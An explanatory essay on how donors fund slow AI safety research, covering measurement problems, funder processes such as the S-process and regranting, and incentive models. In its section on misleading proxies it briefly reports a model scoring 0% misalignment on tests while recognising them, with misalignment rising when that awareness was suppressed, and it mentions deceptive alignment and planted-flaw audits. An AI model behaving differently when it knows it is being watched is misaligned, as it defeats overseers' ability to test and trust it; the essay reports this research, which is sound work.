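# Funding slow AI safety research when donors want quick, demonstrable results

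## What is long-horizon AI safety research, and why is its progress hard to measure?

AI safety research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, how to detect when they do not, and how to limit the harm when they fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts the technical side of the field into four areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and severe a harm would be. Development is building trustworthy systems, and control is monitoring finished systems and stepping in when they misbehave. Societal resilience is preparing for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop.

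Some AI safety research gives a usable answer within months. Long-horizon research is work whose backers expect its main benefits to come well after the usual grant of one or two years has ended. (In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a 2025 invitation to apply for funding, Open Philanthropy expected each project to run for between six months and two years.) Donors, who provide the money, and funders, who decide which work it supports, are sometimes the same people or organisations. Both want to know that the money is doing some good, often within a year or two. By then, a slow research agenda, meaning a programme of work built around one idea of how to make AI safe, may have few results and no reliable way to demonstrate its progress.

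### How soon different kinds of research show results

Researchers test for dangerous capabilities by checking whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network or help a novice make a biological weapon. They score the model on a set of tasks, or they run an uplift study, which compares how far people get with and without the model's help. A team can often finish such a test in months, and the result is immediately useful because developers rely on it when deciding whether to release a model. But a quick test isn't necessarily accurate. Casper and Mindermann call AI auditing an immature field and describe a cycle in which new benchmarks (standardised tests) appear, improve, are gamed and then saturate, meaning the best models score too high to be told apart. They also report consistent gaps between what AI agents achieve on benchmarks and what they do reliably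 in real work.

Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, takes years. Training a modern AI model produces billions of numbers rather than human-written rules, and researchers try to work out which concepts those numbers encode and how the model combines them. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, dates the early era of this research to 2014. Writing in 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, meaning a scan that would detect a wide range of faults, including a tendency to deceive. If he is right, the scan will arrive 16 to 21 years after the research began. Others who know the field well doubt that it will arrive at all. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founding figures, reports Nanda's view that its most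 ambitious vision is probably dead. The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, but two of the people best placed to judge it disagree about whether its central goal is within reach.

A mathematical theory of alignment may take about a decade to develop. Alignment means giving an AI system the behaviour, goals and values that people intend, and some theorists think nobody yet understands goals or agents well enough to do this for very capable systems. John Wentworth's *The Plan* sets out one agenda for developing such a theory. He wants to know, for example, how to examine a trained network and determine whether anything in it pursues its own goals, and what those goals are. He wants explanations structured roughly like mathematical proofs, because a formula fitted to today's networks would probably fail on future designs. He expected to need about five years to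 reach a workable paradigm, in which researchers know which questions to ask and have tools to answer them. Applying it to AI systems would come after that. His median guess was that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans) would arrive in 10 to 15 years, and he thought the plan had a better than even chance of working in time.

Slow agendas can still produce useful results along the way. Wentworth expected his work on abstraction, which studies how minds divide the world into concepts such as "tree", to yield interpretability tools long before the whole theory was ready. Theory and testing differ not only in how long they take but also in how people can check the quality of the work. Joe Carlsmith sorts research by the kind of check available in an essay on handing alignment research over to AI systems. In some domains, success means raising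 a number. In ordinary empirical science, people run experiments, argue about what the results mean, and settle many of the arguments with further experiments. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and futurism, people can only think and argue, and he considers the human record of judging such work fairly weak.

Capability tests and most interpretability work fall on the empirical side of this division. Alignment theory falls on both sides. A mathematician can check whether a proof is valid, but whether the theorem captures anything that matters for the safety of a real system is a conceptual question. Readers' comments under *The Plan 2025 Update*, a later instalment by Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell, illustrate the difficulty. One reader saw little progress given how close the two had thought they were, but admitted that he had not followed the research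 in detail since the summer of 2024. Another estimated that the existing literature already held at least 10,000 contributions to the understanding of concepts in the same tier as theirs. Both comments are informal and may be unfair, but neither side could point to an experiment, and a funder who had asked these readers to assess the work would have learned mostly about their intuitions.

Theoretical topics can become testable. Carlsmith notes that deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might only pretend to share its makers' goals, began as a theoretical topic, and that researchers could study it experimentally once models grew more capable.

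### What funders can judge, and how

An output is what a project directly produces, such as a paper, a proof, a dataset or a tool. An outcome is a change in the world that the output was meant to bring about, such as a safer AI system. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for an outcome that nobody can measure, such as citations. For example, a team might build software for reading a model's internal activity. The software is the output, and the outcome would be a developer using it to catch a deceptive model before release. The software's score on a standard test and the number of other teams that adopt it are proxies. A first-year progress report will usually consist of outputs and proxies, because there are no outcomes to report yet.

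Results-based evaluation means judging a grant by the outputs or outcomes it has achieved, while process-based evaluation means judging it by the quality of the reasoning, methods, people and decisions, whatever has come of them so far. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction when discussing whether to trust a piece of research. For example, a reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can examine the book itself or how it came about, including who wrote it. He observes that people nearly always do both, and rely more on the process when they are less able to assess the product. A scientist reading a colleague's paper usually has good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to get things right, and relies on that evidence a good deal without noticing. But Carlsmith points out that alignment researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good,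 so a funder who relies on expert opinion first has to decide which experts to believe.

Whether to judge results or process is a separate choice from how to judge them, though people often confuse the two choices. A funder can assess either one with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with points or weights, or leave the judgement to someone's discretion.

| | With a rubric | With discretion |
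|---|---|---|
| Judging results | A panel awards points for papers, datasets and benchmark gains | An expert reads the finished work and decides whether it mattered |
| Judging process | A panel scores the methods, the team and the plan against fixed criteria | A grant officer questions the researcher and forms a view of how well they reason |

The distinction between rubrics and results-based evaluation matters when fixing a funding scheme. Switching from counting papers to scoring research plans on a 40-point form would do little for researchers who object to box-ticking. Giving a sympathetic grant officer full discretion would not necessarily help those who object to being asked for findings too early, because the officer could still judge them on early results.

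### Four obstacles to measurement

The most familiar obstacle is delay. Open Philanthropy warned in its call that in any field, fundamental research often takes many years or even decades to yield techniques that people can use. The history of interpretability suggests that interim results may also fail to point steadily in one direction. By Amodei's account, researchers working on image models between 2014 and 2020 found individual neurons that responded to cars or to wheels, and could trace how one fed into the other. When Anthropic's team turned to language models in 2021, they found that most neurons responded to an incoherent jumble of concepts, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. This blocked progress for a while. The team then used sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a model's internal activity as a combination of many candidate concepts, only a few of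 them active at any moment. They found over 30 million of these cleaner concepts, which they call features, in a single commercial model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later decided that the method did not justify the effort the field was spending on it. An annual reviewer could reasonably have rated this line of work high, then low, then high, then low again, and its eventual value is still unknown.

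It is also hard for outsiders to attribute progress to a particular grant. Even when research succeeds, a funder has to ask what would have happened without the grant, since others might have done the work. Amodei says that Anthropic found the use of sparse autoencoders "in parallel with others", and that the technique itself already existed in signal processing. If one of those teams had lacked money, the field would probably still have had the method, somewhat later. Funding that team made the method available sooner, perhaps by a few months, but no report can state the difference because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant. Commercial incentives add to the uncertainty. Carlsmith expects companies to put great effort into checking the work of AI systems in general, because many profitable tasks require it, so a charity that funds research on that subject may be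 paying for something that would have happened anyway. A grant can also receive too little credit. Wentworth hoped that engineers would apply his algorithms to interpretability while he moved on to other questions. If they had, the visible success would have appeared in somebody else's report.

Progress is also hard to measure when success means that a disaster doesn't happen. Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and that a piece of safety research cuts this to 0.5%. That would be an enormous achievement, but the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would only rise from about 90% to 95%, so a funder could learn almost nothing from a quiet decade about whether the research had worked. The same is true for any rare event. It is also hard to show that the research is needed. Amodei argues that because nobody can see inside the models,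 definitive evidence of large-scale risk is hard to find, which makes it hard to rally support for work on the risk. Researchers can partly address this by deliberately creating the danger in a laboratory. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The organisers could recognise success because they knew what the flaw was, but we can only extrapolate from this to whether the tools would find a flaw that nobody had planted.

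Sparse autoencoders also supply the best-documented example of proxies that improve while the outcome does not. The standard way to score one is to rebuild the model's internal activity from the handful of concepts the autoencoder has picked out and measure the error. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on the method and found designs that lowered this error. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they write that they could not tell what the improvement meant. A perfect score would have been wonderful but was out of reach, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for the method to be useful, or for which purposes.

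Results were less encouraging when researchers tested the method on practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tested whether it helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests when the requests differed from those in the training examples. It did worse than linear probes, a technique that needs much less compute and fits one simple classifier to the model's internal activity. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked at several uses where the method had seemed promising, such as spotting poor-quality datasets, and got similar results from simple alternatives. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they concluded that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built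 an artificial case in which they knew the true features in advance, and found that the method recovered only 9% of them. Google DeepMind still considers the method useful for discovering things in a model that nobody thought to look for, and Kantamneni and colleagues leave open that it may help with other tasks. But for a year or more, a funder who tracked the standard score would have seen it improve without learning about these weaknesses.

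Direct tests of a model's behaviour can mislead in the same way. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers weakened the internal signal linked to that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. This only partly removed the model's awareness of the test, so the true rate could be higher.

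Researchers disagree about what to do with bad proxies. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for better ones, in the form of objective tasks on today's models that are each tied to a concrete safety goal. His DeepMind team holds that tight feedback speeds up research even if general AI is 20 years away, and it distrusts long-term bets that lack such feedback. It also warns against optimising any single measure too hard. A lie detector that only catches a model writing down its intention to lie would score perfectly on a careless benchmark but miss real deception. In *The Plan*, Wentworth argues that nobody yet understands the goal of alignment well enough to recognise a step towards it, so improving a proxy is like extending the range of gliders in the hope of reaching the moon. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the DeepMind approach, adds that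 a team pursuing both understanding and a metric will in practice prioritise the metric. The two sides differ on whether a good proxy can come before a good theory. The evidence favours Nanda when the aim is to catch a known misbehaviour in an existing model, since simple tests exposed the weakness of sparse autoencoders when years of theorising about them had not. Nobody has the evidence to settle the question for systems that do not exist yet.

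### How little an early report can reveal

A small calculation shows how these obstacles affect what a funder can learn from a progress report. Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 10% chance of being sound, meaning that it would work if someone carried it through. After a year, the researchers submit a report, which is either good or bad. The report has a 60% chance of being good if the agenda is sound and a 50% chance if it is unsound.

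Of 1,000 agendas like this one, about 100 would be sound and 900 would not. Good reports would come from 60 of the sound agendas and 450 of the unsound ones. Since 60 of the 510 good reports come from sound agendas, a funder who receives a good report should raise the estimated chance that the agenda is sound from 10% to 11.8%. Of the 490 bad reports, 40 come from sound agendas, so a bad report should lower the estimate to 8.2%. A page of findings from a year of work therefore changes the funder's estimate by about two percentage points in either direction.

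If the probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.3, 90 sound agendas and 270 unsound ones out of the 1,000 produce good reports, so the estimate after a good report is 25%. After a bad report it is 1.6%, because only 10 of the 640 bad reports come from sound agendas.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. In the first case, a good report is 1.2 times as likely from a sound agenda as from an unsound one. In the second, it is three times as likely. If successive reports were independent, two good reports of the second kind would raise the estimate from 10% to 50%. It would take twelve of the first kind to get just short of 50%, and at one report a year, that is longer than most funders will wait. The quiet decade in the earlier example has a ratio of about 1.05.

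The difference also affects the funder's decision. If the funder renews any grant whose agenda has at least a 5% chance of being sound, the weak report can never change the decision, because the chance is 8.2% after a bad report and 11.8% after a good one. The researchers and the funder spend time writing and reading it without affecting where the money goes. The stronger report does change the decision when it is bad, but one sound agenda in ten will get a bad report and lose its funding.

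How concrete a report looks does not affect the calculation. Competent people working on a mistaken idea can usually still produce concrete results, such as three published papers and a 20% gain on a benchmark, and then the ratio is close to one. The falling reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders was evidence of this sort. A prediction that the agenda's supporters made in advance, and that would probably fail if they were wrong, can be stronger evidence even if it fits in a sentence. Google DeepMind applies nearly the same standard when it chooses proxy tasks, telling researchers to ask whether success would really change their minds about their progress towards the goal. A funder seldom knows the two probabilities and has to guess them, but can ask, before requesting any report, how likely the same good news would be if the agenda were a dead end.

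### Where the pressure for quick results comes from

Some of the pressure comes from donors, who must choose between causes. Someone with a million dollars to give can spend it on malaria nets, whose effect on child deaths researchers have measured in trials, or on a theory of agency that may or may not matter in ten years. Even a patient donor might ask the theorists for something to compare with the nets. Boards and government ministers must also justify their spending to others. A foundation's trustees meet on a yearly cycle, and a minister answers to a parliament that votes on annual budgets. Both can easily defend paying for a finished dataset, but it is very hard to defend spending whose benefit is that a disaster did not occur.

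Funders also fear backing a dead end. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and set a higher bar for three of them, which it advised applicants to avoid if they had other options. Two of the three were conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, those far more capable than any human. Open Philanthropy set this higher bar even though it acknowledged in the same document an "important and salient possibility" that no approach now under discussion would be enough for such systems. The higher bar is defensible because most new ideas in an immature field are wrong, and a grant officer has few ways to tell early on which ones are right.

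## Who pays for AI safety research, and how do they choose?

Open Philanthropy's bar for grants matters because the organization supplies most of the money in the field. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025 and turned its focus areas into funds that other donors can support, but it still relies mainly on money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give about $1 billion in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports individual researchers and new projects, gives about $3 million a year.

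### How much money there is

These figures, and most of those in the table below, are rough estimates made in mid-2026 by an organization that raises money in the same field. The 2025 figure for Coefficient covers only the grants it has published. The 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is double the amount added to a running total on its website in the first half of the year. The figure for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, comes from a job advertisement. Some money is counted twice because funders also give to each other.

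| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M in 226 grants | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34M in 89 grants | $20–40M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M in 27 grants | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M in 234 grants | $6M |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $15–25M in its first round |

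Not all of this money pays for research. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a notice from a training programme for safety researchers, says that Coefficient's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. Well over half of the $400 million may therefore have gone to other work, such as policy and training. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI developer OpenAI, also includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people in its AI programme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports several causes, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts its 2025 funding for AI at about $29 million.

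Governments also pay for some of the work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme, with partners that include Microsoft and the Australian government. According to the institute, the partners have brought the total available to £27 million, including £5.6 million, or about a fifth, from OpenAI, whose own models need the research.

The totals for late 2026 could change quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund scheduled the results of its main 2026 round for September and the results of three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, for the end of November. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors consider the same applications, is due to announce its first recommendations around 22 October. Manifund, which runs a public funding platform, says people generally expect much more money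 to arrive soon from donors who earned it at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million at Coefficient and about $26,000 at Manifund. A researcher who needs a year's salary therefore deals with different funders than one who wants to start an institute, and those funders choose in different ways.

### How Coefficient chooses

Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications. According to MATS, grantmakers there interview outside experts, write assessments of neglected projects and try to persuade people to take them on, sometimes by founding a new organisation. This can benefit slow research, because a grantmaker who has decided that a problem matters can look for someone to work on it before anyone has results to show.

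Coefficient also publishes calls for proposals. In the 2025 technical call, applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. It then asked promising applicants for a research plan, a timeline, a budget and a description of their organisation. For a small grant, these documents and a short video call would usually be enough. Larger grants required further discussion of the evaluators' main concerns. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months. Grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million.

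Open Philanthropy marked eight of its 21 research areas as favourites. Nearly all of them involve experiments on language models, such as planting a hidden flaw in a model and testing whether standard methods remove it. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew and was not a ranking of what mattered most. Favouring familiar areas is a sensible way to avoid bad grants, since evaluators make fewer mistakes in areas they know. It also meant that someone with an unfamiliar theory had 300 words to interest an evaluator who might not know the subject.

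Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* lists three main criteria for choosing grants: how important the problem is, how much other funders neglect it, and how tractable it is (whether there is a clear path to progress). Evaluators also consider the best and worst plausible outcomes and look for people with strong track records, because Coefficient has found that past performance predicts future results. Senior leaders formally approve the grants but often defer to the staff who know the subject. Coefficient doesn't require its evaluators to agree, because it believes committees tend to filter out unusual ideas.

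In the terms of the previous section, this is mostly process-based evaluation with discretion. But Coefficient adds a condition that is hard for some long-horizon research to meet. It tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and "legible outputs" (products an outsider can recognise), and it turns down a project if its staff aren't sure what success would look like. An interpretability team can meet this condition by promising a tool. Wentworth, who was still working out which questions to ask, would find it harder. He could promise papers, but Coefficient couldn't tell from them whether he was asking the right questions.

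### The case for funding work that will probably fail

Coefficient accepts that much of the work it funds will achieve nothing. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, called this approach hits-based giving. He argued that a few very large successes may account for most of the good a funder does, so it can be right to back work that will probably fail.

Suppose one grant is certain to produce 3 units of benefit, and another has a 5% chance of producing 100 units and otherwise produces nothing. The second grant produces 5 units on average (0.05 × 100), so a funder who makes many grants will do more good by choosing the risky ones, even though 19 out of 20 will fail. In an example from Coefficient Giving, the funder would be indifferent between a $1 million grant that certainly prevents 500 deaths and one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, because both prevent 500 deaths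 on average.

Karnofsky also gave historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which people often credit with saving a billion lives. The heiress Katharine McCormick paid for early research on the contraceptive pill when governments and other funders avoided it. Karnofsky argued that philanthropists are unusually well placed to make such bets because they don't need to earn a profit or justify themselves to voters.

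These examples show that philanthropy sometimes produces enormous successes. Funders also need to know how often it does, but nobody has counted the comparable grants that failed. In the example above, if the true chance of success is 2% rather than 5%, the risky grant is worth only 2 units and the funder should choose the safe one. The break-even point is 3%, and few people can tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance when they assess a new theory of how minds work. Coefficient now acknowledges part of this problem. It suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats that as a practical reason to favour safer grants in some cases.

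A funder who expects most grants to fail also can't easily tell bad luck from bad judgement. For example, two funders might each make 20 grants, with each grant producing 100 units of benefit if it succeeds. The first funder chooses grants with a 5% chance of success, while the second chooses badly and picks grants with a 1% chance, which makes them worse than the safe alternative. The first has a 36% chance of having no successes, and the second has an 82% chance. If a donor initially thinks a funder is equally likely to be either kind, 20 failures in a row should only raise the donor's estimate of the chance of bad judgement from 50% to 70%.

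A longer record would be more informative. The good funder has only a 0.6% chance of making 100 grants without a success, compared with 37% for the bad one. But in slow research each grant may take ten years to succeed or fail, and the donor will have to decide many times before then whether to continue.

A funder's record is hard to judge when the work it funds is slow. Coefficient lists its grants for gene drives, a genetic technique that could suppress malaria-carrying mosquitoes, among the bets that haven't succeeded so far. The grants have advanced the science but have not yet saved any lives. They may have been a mistake, or they may need another ten years.

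Some funders try to test their judgement sooner by making predictions. Coefficient's grant investigators estimate the odds that a grant will succeed and track those forecasts, and Longview also attaches quantitative predictions to its grants. For example, a grantmaker might give a 70% chance that a team will hire two engineers and publish a working tool within 18 months. If the grantmaker makes 50 predictions at 70%, about 35 should come true, and if only 20 do, the grantmaker has been overconfident. Funders can spot poor judgement much faster this way than by waiting for a rare success. However, the predictions that resolve within 18 months are about outputs and proxies, so a grantmaker could forecast hires and publications very accurately while being wrong about which agendas will make AI safer.

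Karnofsky also feared that having to explain grants publicly would make his staff avoid good ones that they expected to have trouble defending in writing. Open Philanthropy therefore had its grantmakers argue for a grant in an internal document, and other staff wrote the public version after decision-makers had approved the basic idea. This protected decisions from outsiders who would want simple evidence, but it also made it harder for them to notice mistakes.

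### Scores and the S-process

Other funders combine the opinions of several people. At LTFF, fund managers score applications from −5 to +5, with negative scores for grants they think would do harm. The fund supports applications whose average score clears a threshold. Negative scores are useful because some safety research could backfire, for example by helping developers build more dangerous models. But averaging can count against divisive work. If the threshold were 2.5, an application that three managers each scored at 3 would pass. One that received the maximum 5 from two managers and −3 from the third would average 2.3 and fail.

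The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money, mostly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, through a procedure called the S-process (the S stands for simulation). Evaluators called recommenders read the applications, and each draws a curve for every applicant showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curve usually slopes downwards, because an organisation's first $100,000 tends to do more good than its fifth. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them controls. An algorithm then divides the money by taking the recommenders in turn. At each turn, it gives some of one recommender's money to the applicant who would do the most good with the next dollar, according to that recommender's curves (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves until a final meeting.

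In a small example, Ana and Ben each control $300,000, which the algorithm hands out in slices of $100,000. The applicants are a group of alignment theorists and a team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The table shows how much Ana and Ben value each further slice an applicant receives, whoever pays for it.

| | 1st slice | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on the theorists | 9 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
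| Ana on the testers | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben on the theorists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the testers | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Ana goes first and gives a slice to the theorists, because she values their first slice at 9 and the testers' first at 7. Ben gives a slice to the testers. Ana chooses the theorists again, because she values their second slice at 7 and the testers' second at 6. Ben gives the testers their second slice. Ana values a third slice for the theorists at only 3 and a third for the testers at 5, so she gives the slice to the testers. Ben gives the testers their fourth. The theorists end up with $200,000 and the testers with $400,000.

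If the fund had averaged the two sets of values and spent the same $600,000 in order of the averages, the testers would have received $500,000 and the theorists $100,000, because Ben's zeros would have halved the theorists' scores. Under the S-process, Ben can decline to fund the theorists but can't stop Ana from funding them. That matters for long-horizon research because experts disagree about which of it is any good, as the previous section explained.

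The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. A panel of three recommenders accounted for $1,561,000 of this, or 97%, the main panel of six for $46,000, and a third panel for nothing. The fund also ran a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's curves, and it gave MIRI nothing. That result fits the pattern in the example above, but it isn't conclusive, because MIRI's other support may already have covered what the average recommender thought it needed. The same round recommended $258,000 for Wentworth's research and $230,000 for that of his colleague David Lorell.

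The S-process can reward applicants for asking for more than they need. Suppose a recommender draws a straight line from full value at the first dollar to zero at the last dollar an applicant could use. If a small theory group says it can use $200,000, its 150,000th dollar has 25% of the value of its first. If the group describes plans for $400,000, the same dollar has 62.5%. Recommenders can correct for this by drawing a curve instead, but a group that needs little more than two salaries still starts at a disadvantage.

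A more serious weakness is lack of time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), a four-time recommender reports that the 2026 round had over 200 applications and that the fund expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours on it. That allows about nine minutes per application, before any meetings. The recommender spent more time than the fund expected, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. Nobody can assess a new mathematical theory in nine minutes, so recommenders presumably rely heavily on what they already know about the applicant. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, another recommender from that round calls the process slow and unpleasant for everyone involved, but guesses that its decisions achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

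Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Commons, a platform meant to fix some of these problems. He plans a round every three months instead of one that takes six to eight (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, and any donor can follow an evaluator, fund projects directly or do both. When two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would support it up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second donor pays the rest.

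Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, so they earn more when more donors trust them. This incentive will help long-horizon research if donors choose evaluators for their reasoning, but if donors choose them for their recent successes, evaluators will have a financial reason to recommend work that succeeds soon.

### Regranting

Regranting replaces the panel with chosen individuals, who each get a budget from the funder and make grants on their own judgement. In 2025, 13 regrantors distributed $2 million through Manifund. For 2026, Manifund proposed to start 10 to 15 people with $100,000 each and give more to those who made exciting grants. It looks for regrantors with good taste, enough time and contact with promising people. Many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI companies.

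Manifund's main argument is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed. In 2023, for example, Joel Becker learned that Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask for a desk and access to models so that he could run experiments. Becker gave him $7,200 to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A grant this small would hardly have been worth a large foundation's time. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and tested the welfare of one of Anthropic's models.

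Manifund chose its examples to raise money, so they don't show how well regrantors do on average. It also judges most of them by what other funders did next. Manifund values its $143,000 of early grants to Timaeus, a research group, at $7.6 million because Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and shared in a $160 million grant from Coefficient. The later grant is evidence that the regrantors spotted something a larger funder came to like, but not yet evidence that AI is safer.

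The same difficulty arises in the larger schemes, which use a form of regranting to move faster. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, trusted individuals called speculators can approve a grant within weeks, and over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one of these grants. Direct grantors have a similar role at Lightcone Commons. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round recommends the project for funding, the $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. Grantors therefore keep their budgets if later rounds recommend the projects they chose, and otherwise run out of money. They get feedback within months, but it measures how well they predict evaluators' opinions. A grantor who backs an agenda that evaluators won't appreciate for ten years would run out of money long before then.

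### How long grants last, and what funders ask for in return

The shortest grants go to individuals. LTFF makes grants of between $5,000 and $200,000, and a typical stipend is about $100,000 a year, so its largest grant would support one researcher for about two years. The 2025 technical call also expected single projects to finish within two years. In a call for work on AI governance that closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving offered between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years. According to its *Request for Proposals*, a published summary of that call, renewal or expansion would depend on the project's success. A researcher with a one-year grant would need some results after nine or ten months, when the application for more money is due.

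Organisations can get longer or more flexible support. The technical call also offered core funding for existing research institutes and start-up money for new academic labs, though Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for founding a new institute. Coefficient Giving sometimes makes multi-year grants so that organisations can hire with confidence, and it has funded some slow work for much longer. It made the first of several large grants to David Baker's protein design lab in 2017, and Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. But Baker was already a leader in his field when the grants began, and few alignment theorists have a comparable record.

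Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly supports academic research, where projects have to fit around university posts. Its 27 grants in 2025 averaged about $370,000. UK AISI, which distributes UK government money, received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives nearly all its money as general support, so recipients can change direction without breaking a promise about a particular project. Its standard condition is that recipients release their intellectual property as open source, with exceptions where openness would make the work less effective. But an organisation that wants more money has to apply again, and the fund warns that past support doesn't guarantee future support. The new application serves as a progress report. Because the recommenders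 change each time, a theorist in the third year of a ten-year agenda may have to explain it from the beginning to people who have never heard of it.

In 2025, about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million the fund recommended was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the organisation raises money elsewhere. Matching pledges made up $1,392,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000. Three recommenders were enough to secure MIRI's offer, but MIRI had to raise money from donors outside the process to collect most of it.

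## What happens when funding follows what can be measured?

Researchers who will need another grant next year have a reason to produce whatever the funder will look at. Economists have studied this pressure for decades, mostly in firms, using models in which a "principal" (here, the funder) pays an "agent" (the researcher) to do work that the principal can't fully observe. Two of these models help explain what happens to long-horizon research. One covers how people divide their effort between measurable and unmeasurable work, and the other whether they risk trying a new method.

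### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) open *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. The paper's model identifies the conditions under which the opponents are right.

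Suppose a funder pays a researcher a fixed sum plus a bonus for each paper. The researcher divides their effort between papers and groundwork that the funder can't measure, such as checking whether a theorem captures anything that matters for a real AI system. Few grants include a per-paper bonus, but renewal has a similar effect. If one more paper raises the chance of renewing a $200,000 grant by 10 percentage points, that paper is worth $20,000 in expected funding.

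A higher reward encourages more work on papers, but it also exposes the researcher to more risk, because luck affects how many papers a project produces. Holmstrom and Milgrom look for the reward rate that creates the most value for both sides together, after subtracting the cost of the effort and the risk. If the researcher does at least some of both tasks, the best rate, α, is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

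| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| B₁ | Benefit of one more unit of effort on papers | 1 |
| B₂ | Benefit of one more unit of effort on groundwork | 1.5 |
| C₁₁ | How fast extra work on papers becomes more costly to the researcher as they do more of it | 1 |
| C₂₂ | The same for groundwork | 1 |
| C₁₂ | How much work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other | 0.5 |
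| rσ² | The researcher's dislike of risk (r) times the amount of luck in measured output (σ²) | 1 |

For each extra unit of effort on papers, the researcher gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of groundwork, which is half a unit here. That extra effort brings a benefit of 1 but loses groundwork worth 0.75 (0.5 × 1.5), leaving a net benefit of 0.25. Dividing this by the formula's denominator, 1.75, gives a best rate of about 0.14. If papers were the researcher's only task, the best rate would be 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5.

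A funder who overlooked groundwork and set the reward rate at 0.5 would do more harm than one who offered no reward. If the values in the table stay the same as effort changes, the researcher would do 0.67 units more work on papers and 0.33 units less groundwork than under a fixed grant. The extra papers would be worth 0.67 and the lost groundwork 0.5, for a net gain of 0.17. That gain would only just offset the researcher's extra effort, and the researcher would also bear a risk equivalent to a loss of 0.125. In this example, any rate above about 0.29 is worse than a fixed grant.

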